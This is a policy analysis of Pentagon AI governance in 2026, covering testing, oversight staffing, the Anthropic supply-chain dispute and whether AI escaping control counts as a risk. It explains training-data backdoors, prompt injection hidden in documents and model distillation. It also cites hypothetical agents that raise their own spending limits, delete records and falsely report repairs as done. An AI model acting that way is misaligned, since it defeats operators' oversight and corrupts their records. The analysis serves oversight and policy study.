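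According to GAO, the job of the department's Responsible AI Division includes both assessing AI rigorously and streamlining the rules that slow it down. In 2023 the department authorized ten positions for the division, including an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the department had filled three of them by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

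The Responsible AI Working Council that Hicks set up in 2021 didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including the generative AI toolkit. Four organizations told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during this gap. The Air Force, for instance, was building its own oversight structure and struggled to find out what others had done, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council is meeting again but still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

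By April 2026 the department had finished 35 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 Responsible AI plan. That is respectable for such a small staff, though the count weights easy and hard tasks equally.

Nine of the ten organizations surveyed said they had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Four hadn't identified any operational risks, and four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. The Marine Corps pointed out that the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks, where some of the most dangerous systems are likely to run.

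The ten systems make up less than 3 percent of the department's 378 reported AI uses, and officials thought the true total was higher. GAO cautioned that the survey can't show how common these problems are. The survey ended five months before Hegseth issued his strategy, so the answers don't measure the strategy's effects. The empty positions and unfinished tasks are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the survey.

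GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staffing problem, and the department agreed to both. But earlier recommendations on similar problems were still open in May 2026. One was that the department finish defining and identifying its AI workforce. Until it does, it can't easily work out how many AI testers it has or needs. Another concerned how its organizations collaborate on AI. GAO now suggests that Congress consider passing a law that requires the department to carry them out.

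### The assessment Congress ordered

Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act requires the secretary to create a cross-functional team, with members from many offices, to design a common framework for assessing AI models (text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. This gives the principles some legal support, although Congress didn't specify which ones it meant.

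The secretary had until June 1, 2026, to set up the team, and has until January 1, 2027, to choose the offices that will lead on particular uses of AI. The team must finish the framework by June 1, 2027, and the department must use it to assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The department has to brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step. The team ends in December 2030, after another office has taken over its duties.

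The department doesn't appear to have announced whether it met the first deadline. It may have created the team and told Congress privately, since the law doesn't require a public statement. As of December 2026, the other deadlines had not yet arrived.

The head of the department's AI office leads the team, so the official responsible for the speed figures will also lead the design of the assessments. The members required by law include Michael's office and the services' purchasing chiefs but not the operational test office. The secretary can add other members, and the office that wrote the AI testing manual would be an obvious choice.

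Basumallik and colleagues worry about the slow schedule because companies release new models many times a year. A model that the department adopts under the 30-day rule could be obsolete before the framework for judging it exists. But testing procedures might outlast any single model, and designing them well takes time.

They also criticize the definition of a "major" system, which requires at least 500 users a year. A scheduling assistant with thousands of users could qualify, while an agent that helps 40 planners choose targets would not, even though its mistakes could be far more serious. The definition also leaves out systems still in research and development. The department can still assess smaller systems, but the law sets no deadline for doing so.

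### Can troops do the testing?

The department's first argument for speed is that old equipment is dangerous. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in January the department would treat barriers to testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". If an approval takes six months, troops may receive a model that its maker has already replaced. A longer process that looks safer can therefore put them at greater risk, especially if an enemy updates its software every few weeks.

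The evidence on delay supports the department. Courtney's figures show that approvals are slow. Even critics such as Kane and Chaudhry, in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), describe the removal of non-statutory barriers as long overdue. Andy Mapes, the AI office's deputy, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that moving the office under Michael has let it work much faster.

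It is harder to tell whether the strategy has produced the speed it promised. Hegseth said that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join the department's GenAI.mil platform by the end of January. It arrived with ChatGPT on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That day an official said the department was "moving at wartime speed". Both models had received approval to handle sensitive unclassified data, but that is a judgment about security and doesn't establish how accurate their answers are.

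The seven leading projects were also supposed to hold their first demonstrations by July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and hadn't commented on the projects' progress. This appears to be the only public account, and it may be too harsh. The strategy called for demonstrations by the systems' users, which could have been held privately, and one of the projects, GenAI.mil, had been in use since December 2025. Publishing the demonstration dates would show whether the department met the deadline.

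The department's AI adoption figures look much better. In June, Rogelberg (2026) reported its claim of a 1,775% increase in AI use, in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. Fewer than half the department's people were using AI at the time. The increase is good evidence that AI is spreading through the department, but it doesn't show whether the systems work, because people can use an unreliable chatbot as often as a reliable one.

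The department also argues that fielding a system is a way of testing it. Cameron Stanley, who runs the AI office, summarized the method to GovConWire: "They tell us what's wrong with it, we fix it, we deploy." He had worked the same way on Project Maven, without waiting for perfection. Troops will try things that no tester imagined, and a million uses will reveal errors too rare to appear in 299 trials.

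Relying on user reports works well for errors that users notice and can survive. If a chatbot puts the wrong date on a travel form, someone will complain and engineers can fix it. But if it leaves a minefield out of a summary, the officer reading it has no reason to complain until someone drives into the minefield. Field reports also don't give a reliable error rate unless someone checks a sample of the answers that users accepted. The department could do this fairly cheaply by having experts recheck a few hundred outputs each month, but it needs the staff.

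Kane and Chaudhry mainly criticize the department for adding AI vendors without adding enough people and facilities to evaluate their products. They note that President Trump's June memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars but didn't name an office to provide it or direct any money to it. They also think rushed testing will slow adoption in the end, because troops stop using systems that surprise them. The department made much the same argument in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI.

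Jack Shanahan, the Joint AI Center's first director, complained of blurred lines between offices. He was talking about management, but his point applies to testing too. If the board waives a test for an agent and the agent later fails, the office that built it, the office that asked for the waiver and the board could each reasonably believe that another was responsible for the risk.

There is not yet enough public evidence to tell whether the waivers and staff cuts have let faulty systems through. That would require a list of the waived tests and a record of how the systems performed afterward. It would also help to know how many serious faults the operational test office found per program before and after the cuts. The office's annual reports would be the natural place to start, but unfortunately they have been removed from the website.

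A Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies to provide some of the missing information. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill's rules for vendors with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. These vendors would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and worrying behavior by a model within seven days of deciding it is significant. They would also have to disclose past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting, and certify every 90 days that their information is still accurate. The department would need enough qualified people to read the reports and decide which models to retest.

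## How do adversaries and vendors figure in the Pentagon's idea of AI risk?

Senators Banks and Gillibrand want AI companies to warn the Defense Department when their models misbehave. In 2026 the department seemed more worried that a company might interfere with a model its troops depended on. It was already concerned that China would field better military AI and that an enemy would attack the AI in American systems.

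### Falling behind

The department has treated delay in adopting AI as a risk since its first AI strategy, written in 2018. It warned then that Chinese and Russian spending on military AI could erode American advantages, and that failing to adopt AI would leave American forces with outdated equipment. Its 2023 strategy again cited the plans of China and other competitors. President Biden made a similar case in an October 2024 memorandum, whose text appears in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. He warned that competitors would gain ground if agencies were slow to use AI, but he also wanted the technology to be safe and trustworthy.

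In January 2026 Hegseth ranked slowness as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". In June President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with his own. The new memorandum doesn't name China, but in it Trump promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries and accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

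Delay is a risk because the old method also misses targets. Suppose soldiers who search drone pictures by eye find 60 percent of enemy vehicles. A new classifier should find 90 percent, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it has a hidden fault and will find only 30 percent. On average it will find 84 percent, so a commander who waits four months for more tests will probably miss vehicles that the classifier would have caught.

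The answer can change if the new system could do harm that the old method could not. An AI agent might work well nine times in ten, then shut down a headquarters' network during a battle the tenth time. The race argument is therefore quite good for systems whose failures are small and separate, but weaker for systems that could fail everywhere at once.

It is also hard to say what evidence would count against hurrying, because the United States has to catch up or protect its lead whether China is ahead or behind. Better information might at least show how fast the United States needs to move. Trump's memorandum tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize studying foreign AI, including how other governments use and regulate it. If competitors do neglect human oversight, some of their systems will presumably fail, and the United States could repeat their mistakes by matching their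 pace.

### Attacks on American AI

Instead of shooting down a drone, an enemy can make its software overlook things, for example by poisoning the data the software learns from. Suppose someone adds a few hundred pictures to the drone classifier's training set in which tanks with a yellow square on the roof are labeled "civilian truck". The classifier learns to ignore anything with a yellow square. It still finds ordinary tanks, so it could pass a test of 299 pictures without an error, and the enemy can then hide its tanks by painting yellow squares on them. Engineers call this kind of hidden weakness a backdoor.

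An attacker who can't reach the training data can look for inputs that fool the finished model. An unusual pattern on a camouflage net might fool a classifier. With a language model, the attacker can hide instructions in a document the model will read. An AI agent sorting captured papers might follow a hidden instruction to mark the rest of a file as unimportant.

The people who build and test each system are mainly responsible for stopping these attacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. In 2023 it set up an AI Security Center, which works with companies and publishes advice on protecting AI systems and their data.

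Theft is mostly a problem for the companies that make the models. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for its training. But an enemy that stole a model American forces use could also test millions of inputs in private to find some that fool the model.

A rival can copy much of a model's ability without stealing the model file, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This method, called distillation, is hard to stop because each question may look like one from an ordinary customer.

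The June memorandum assigned the AI Security Center to help defend against both. By early October, the Defense Department and several other agencies were to partner through the center with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI, including against "malicious distillation attacks". The government might share intelligence about threats, help companies vet their staff, strengthen data center security, or join them in attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The memorandum also assigned the NSA's director to help write basic security practices and standard testing methods for national security AI.

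In June, Executive Order 14409 also put the NSA in charge of developing a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies can let the government examine especially capable models for 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, so the government may never examine a dangerous model if its developer declines to take part.

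According to the Congressional Research Service, the order appears to shift the focus from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. The June memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" has a similar emphasis, mentioning technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks but not a working system that acts against its operators. The definition also includes "unintentional performance degradation", which officials could probably stretch to cover some such cases.

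### The rule against vendor interference

Trump's memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule covers suppliers as well as enemy hackers, and it applies even if a supplier shows no sign of meaning harm.

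The wording leaves some doubt about what a company may do with permission. The phrase about approval may apply only to modifications, which would bar any company from having an off switch, or to the whole list, which would let a company keep one if the government agreed. The second reading would be more useful, because the company that built a model may be the first to discover that something is wrong with it.

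Suppose a company learns that its AI agent has been deleting files belonging to customers outside the military. It could switch the agent off for those customers the same day, but it would have to persuade the Defense Department to act on the military's copy. That is reasonable, since a sudden shutdown during a battle could get people killed. Still, the department would need someone who could take the company's call, understand the problem and decide quickly.

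Agencies can enforce the rule through "contractual clauses or other means", which vary greatly in strength. A contract can forbid a company to shut off a model running on its own computers, but the company could still do it. If the government runs its own copy on computers the company can't reach, the company loses both the right and the ability to shut it off.

The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with its policies. This applies to subcontractors too. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as testing or urgent operations, but must report each one to the White House.

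### The dispute with Anthropic

By the time Trump signed the memorandum, the department had been in a public fight with one supplier, Anthropic, for more than three months. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude language models since 2024. Much of the history appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

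Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

In fall 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the department's technology chief.

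Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. A military tester might have made the same argument. Amodei also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the limits.

The department objected to a company deciding which lawful operations its product could support. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander would understandably find that unacceptable. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic didn't object to that use, and Michael didn't identify any attempt to stop it.

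When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without Anthropic's limits on its use. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

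Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safety measures in that deal "safety theater".

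In a four-page justification dated March 2, three days after the announcement, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

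The government continued to deal with Anthropic after the Defense Department designated the company a security risk. In April Anthropic offered agencies a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports that the California court cited, the NSA, whose job includes protecting American AI from attack, began using it.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had invoked two laws. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's actions on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the other law. The court weighed financial harm to one company against interference with the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

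On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. Lin thought this meant secret acts, such as planting malicious code, and didn't cover a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business.

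She also found faults in the procedure. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but Michael had written it while negotiating with the company he was assessing. He explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after the 2025 reorganizations. Those changes had put the same official in charge of both buying the technology quickly and judging whether its supplier was dangerous.

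Nobody disputed that once Anthropic had given the department or its contractors a finished copy of Claude, the company couldn't change it or shut it down. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the danger of updates. The government's lawyers later argued that the company might poison a future version.

On this evidence, the copies of Claude on government systems already met much of the rule that Trump issued in June. An update would be a new model, and the department and outside cloud companies would test it before approving it. Those tests could still miss a well-hidden backdoor, for the same reason that a test with 299 pictures could miss the yellow squares. But many suppliers of defense software could try to slip something harmful into an update, as Lin pointed out, and excluding one of them does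 nothing about the others.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerns a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in the continued use of Claude. The court noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority also found that the department had acted because of the contract terms, not the company's views on regulating AI.

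Katsas was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's finding about access doesn't fully address his concern, because a model can refuse a task due to its training even if its maker has no access to it. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. Refusals are much easier to test for than backdoors, because testers can give a model 299 lawful tasks and count how many it declines.

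The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes a broader case for the department, arguing that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger an operation even if it intends no sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. This is a good reason for the department to avoid depending on a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Lin agreed that the department could choose its own vendors. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules wouldn't deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor, since other companies build Claude into their products. Lin noted that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that existing rules seemed to offer ways to handle it.

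On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the court's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it meant. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

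The case was still open in November. For now, the D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The department has also added suppliers, with ChatGPT and Grok joining GenAI.mil in August. The June memorandum criticizes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and directs agencies to make it easier to adopt models from several companies.

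### Whose control?

In most of these texts, "control" means that the government alone commands an AI system. Trump's memorandum is meant to safeguard "the constitutional chain of command", which it defines as the succession of people through whom "authority, direction, and control" are exercised. Its rule on interference protects that chain from companies and enemies. Hegseth raised the same concern when he accused Anthropic of seeking a veto. None of this deals with an AI system that its rightful commanders can't direct.

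Some passages do concern the system's own behavior. The memorandum requires AI to be steerable and controllable, and it defines those terms by how a system can be shaped, monitored and corrected, whoever owns it. It also directs agencies to prioritize research on both qualities. Even the rule on ending contracts could apply to such behavior, because a company that kept supplying models that evaded their operators would arguably be acting against the memorandum's policies.

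The administration has also treated a model's abilities as a danger in themselves, regardless of who gives the model orders. The Congressional Research Service mentions, for example, that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities.

The clearest exceptions come from the lawsuits. In his memo, Michael worried that Claude might "drift" or contain hidden biases, though he blamed the drift on new data from Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin came closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers, explaining in the statement of undisputed facts that language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals,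 and that the risk grows when models act with little supervision.

The government could have relied much more on this unpredictability in its argument, but the same argument would have applied equally to Claude's replacements. It conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and based its case against the company on a lack of trust.

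## Is an AI system escaping control really out of scope?

The judges and lawyers in the Anthropic cases discussed unpredictable AI only in passing, so the cases don't settle whether the Defense Department counts AI systems escaping human control as a risk. This section checks whether each of the main documents mentions escape from control, requires a test for it, and makes an office responsible for it. A document may do one of these without the others. If a strategy warns of runaway AI but orders no test, program managers can agree with it and change nothing. If testers find something alarming but nobody is responsible for dealing with it, the problem may go unfixed, as did the Patriot's identification fault, which people knew about before the war.

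Two Defense Department documents partly address the risk of an AI system escaping control. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to analyze emergent behavior, and the "governable" principle requires an off switch, but neither mentions a system that hides what it is doing or resists being turned off.

### JASON's advice in 2017

JASON is an independent group of scientists that advises the government, mostly on sensitive subjects. The department's research and engineering office sponsored its January 2017 report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. Elon Musk had been calling AI humanity's biggest existential threat, and the scientists explained in it why they disagreed.

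The scientists pointed out that most AI researchers were building systems for particular tasks, such as recognizing images. A much smaller group was pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could do any task a person can. The frightening predictions were all about AGI, which wasn't where the field was advancing quickly. According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, the scientists thought AGI had "high visibility, disproportionate to its size or present level of success". They didn't see a breakthrough in general machine thinking in Google's AlphaGo, which had recently beaten human champions at the board game Go.

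They also disliked the department's use of the word "autonomous". People are autonomous because they have goals of their own, whereas an "autonomous" weapon follows a complicated set of rules in response to what its sensors detect, which is closer to what most people mean by "automatic". The Federation of American Scientists (2017) quoted their conclusion that existing weapons were "not even a small step" toward "the ability to set independent goals or intent".

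JASON therefore said the department's investment in AGI "should be modest" and recommended putting more money into AI that helps people do their jobs. The scientists were worried about engineering. AI researchers had not worked systematically on reliability, ease of maintenance and debugging, or resistance to attack, and it was unclear whether the usual methods of verification and validation would work on AI. Deep neural networks, the technology behind most of the recent progress, were "almost unknowably intricate" and could fail in ways that people had little intuition for. The scientists called this a potential roadblock to military use, especially in lethal systems.

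This was mostly good advice at the time. Even Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to support research on protecting humanity's future, told Motherboard that existential threats were unlikely in the near term. He was more concerned about an arms race in autonomous weapons.

Part of JASON's argument is now out of date. Its scientists recommended modest spending because AGI was "not currently" advancing rapidly, but by January 2026 the department was planning to give general-purpose AI models to all three million of its people. JASON had also sensibly advised the department to keep a group of knowledgeable staff tracking the fastest-moving areas of AI, and such a group could have warned the department when the pace changed.

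Another part of the argument was weak from the beginning because the scientists seem to have assumed that a machine must set its own goals before it can work against people. The supply agent had no independent goal. It raised its own spending limit because the limit kept it from buying the supplies its operators had asked for. Danny Hillis made nearly the same point to the Defense Innovation Board less than three years later, when he described AI systems finding tricky ways around their rules.

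The report's influence on policy is hard to judge. A Defense Department spokesperson told Motherboard that officials read and carefully consider all of JASON's recommendations. Steven Aftergood, who first reported on the study for the Federation of American Scientists, called such reports "purely advisory" but often influential. The scientists had received only unclassified briefings, mostly from academics, and none about the department's own development programs. The report is therefore good evidence of what the department's advisers thought in 2017, but it was not a decision by the department that escape from control was out of scope.

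### Biden's memorandum and the Commerce Department

President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, came much closer to naming the risk. In the copy on AGORA, the section on safety puts the Commerce Department in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before companies release them. The tests cover risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy".

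The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had 180 days to start testing at least two frontier models, if companies cooperated. The tests had to cover whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. Both abilities bear fairly directly on what an AI system could do if it escaped its operators' control.

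These questions are still about ability. A tester might order a model to copy itself to another computer and record whether it succeeds. Success shows that the model could escape if it tried, but not whether it would try without being asked. Measuring ability first makes sense, because a model that can't copy itself when told to is unlikely to do so on its own.

NSM-25 gave the military almost none of this work. It required the Defense Department's National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of how well models could help with hacking, and the Department of Energy to do the same for nuclear and radiological dangers. It did not order any agency to develop classified tests of autonomy. The Defense Department's main task in the section was research with seven other agencies on subjects such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and on making AI more secure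 and reliable.

The division of labor also meant that the military could have bought an AI agent without anyone being required to test it for autonomy. The AI Safety Institute had orders to test models for autonomy, but its responsibilities did not extend to judging systems that the government might use for national security. NSM-25 left that to the agencies considering them, and the section on safety risks did not order the military to look for autonomy.

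### Trump's memorandum and four definitions

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Assurance is one of the new memorandum's four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. The memorandum requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each of those four words.

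"Reliable" has its usual engineering meaning of performing as required under given conditions. A robust system can "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", even those its designers never intended it for. The supply agent would be reliable if it ordered the right parts on an ordinary day, and robust if it still did so after a supplier reorganized its catalog.

The other two definitions are more relevant to escape from control. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". Controllability is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". When the supply agent raised its spending limit and deleted the record, it failed both standards. Its developers had not shaped it to respect the limit, and its operators couldn't see what it had done,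 so they couldn't correct it. The memorandum therefore covers the agent, although it contains no phrase such as "escape from control" or "misalignment".

However, the definition of steerability works only if people state their objectives well, and much of the difficulty of alignment is that they often don't. The agent that marked repair requests as complete without anyone doing the repairs was pursuing its stated objective perfectly, so an official could call it steerable.

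Only one of the required qualities, reliability, appears in the passage on testing. Agencies must use testing, evaluation, validation and verification to assure the confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability of AI systems. An official could reasonably argue that agencies must also test for the other three required qualities, since they have to "assure" them and can hardly do that without evidence. But an official who wants to save time can point out that the memorandum doesn't expressly tie testing to steerability or control.

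The definition of AI incident response is even narrower. It centers on malfunctions and attacks, though it also covers lost or leaked data. Operators could therefore report a data spill if an agent copied classified files to the wrong network. But the definition would not clearly cover an agent that quietly gave itself new permissions and did its job better as a result.

The memorandum does assign some relevant work. The NSA's director had to help write standard testing methods by October 3. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director are to review the methods, which are then to be published "where appropriate". No public version appears to exist. A plan for computing resources should also include a national security test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. Either project could include tests for systems that evade their operators, but the memorandum doesn't require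 such tests.

Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, read the memorandum generously in separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the standard requires AI to be controllable "when it drifts" and "severable the moment it goes wrong". This goes a little beyond the text, because corrective action could be much milder than disconnecting the system. Nguyen also warns that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it.

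Michael Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" between the two memorandums. That is true of accountability, his main subject, because both aim to keep commanders responsible for how they use AI. It is less true of escape from control. NSM-25 listed a risk close to it and directed a civilian office to measure it. NSPM-11 dropped that instruction and required systems to have qualities opposite to that risk. This is an improvement in one way, because the new requirement applies to AI the military uses, but readers now have to infer the risk from the requirement.

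### "Imperfect alignment"

In a paragraph of the January 2026 strategy headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth tells officials to treat the danger of moving too slowly as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment".

The sentence may use "alignment" to mean agreement among offices on a plan, as people in large organizations often do. Reaching that agreement can take months. The Department of War uses the verb "align" in this sense twice elsewhere in the same document. It describes the strategy as "aligned with America's AI Action Plan", and it orders the AI office to make sure that existing guidance "aligns with the directives" in the new one. On this reading, Hegseth was telling his staff to start before everyone had agreed.

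It may instead be about the behavior of AI models. The strategy is about AI, the next paragraph is about frontier models, and the companies that sell the department its models use the word in that sense. "Risks" would also be a rather strong word for a disagreement between two offices.

The first reading is somewhat more likely, given how the rest of the document uses the word, but nobody outside the department can be sure. Commentators have drawn conclusions from the sentence without settling which reading is right. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) cites it as a sign that the department tolerates more risk than Congress does. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) quotes it as part of a policy that "reflects an appropriate urgency".

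If Hegseth meant the behavior of models, the department's idea of risk clearly includes misalignment, because he had considered it and decided that delay was worse. Critics could still dispute that ranking. If he meant agreement among offices, the strategy doesn't mention misaligned models at all.

Either way, the strategy doesn't require any tests for misaligned AI or assign an office to watch for it. The omission is notable because the strategy also calls for AI agents to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (finding and attacking targets). It also asks for a playbook on the "rapid and secure" use of agents in office work. "Secure" is the closest it comes to a safeguard against agents that misbehave, and that word usually means protection from outsiders.

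### The committee Congress ordered

The best evidence that escape from control is within scope comes from Congress. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds proposed that the department create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). Congress put a version of the idea, under a different name, into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

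The law gave the Secretary of Defense until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee. The deputy secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the head of the department's AI office. Unlike the small staff in charge of Responsible AI, these people can change how the department works.

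The list omits the Under Secretary for Policy, whose office oversees Directive 3000.09, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office would probably have to turn any new policy into tests. The secretary can add representatives of both offices. It would be odd to plan for AI that people can override without consulting the office that checks whether the override works.

The committee has six duties. It must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and for reducing their risks. It must forecast the technologies that could lead to such systems, such as AI agents and chips modeled on the brain. It must also assess the direction of adversaries' AI development, study how advanced AI would affect American commanders, develop a strategy for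 adopting and overseeing it, and prepare defenses against adversaries who use it.

The fifth of these, the strategy, comes closest to escape from control. It has to describe ethical, policy and technical guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" in place, though only "to the extent practical". It must also assess "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence", whether by technical means, policy or other controls. A thorough assessment would have to consider whether an AI system might stop people from overriding it, but the committee could also take the phrase to mean only whether people have the buttons and procedures to do so. The guardrails have to prevent "misuse", which is something people do with AI, and the law does not mention systems that act against their operators.

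Congress also left AGI undefined. According to Kraus, an earlier version of the act described it as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Without a definition, the committee can start from the agents the department already uses or treat the whole subject as a matter for the distant future.

Other parts of the same act keep to the department's usual idea of risk. Section 1513, for example, requires a framework of security standards for military AI, which will apply to companies through their contracts. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the dangers it lists include insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering by adversaries. These are all things that people do to an AI system. Section 1535 is unusual because it concerns what the system itself might become capable of.

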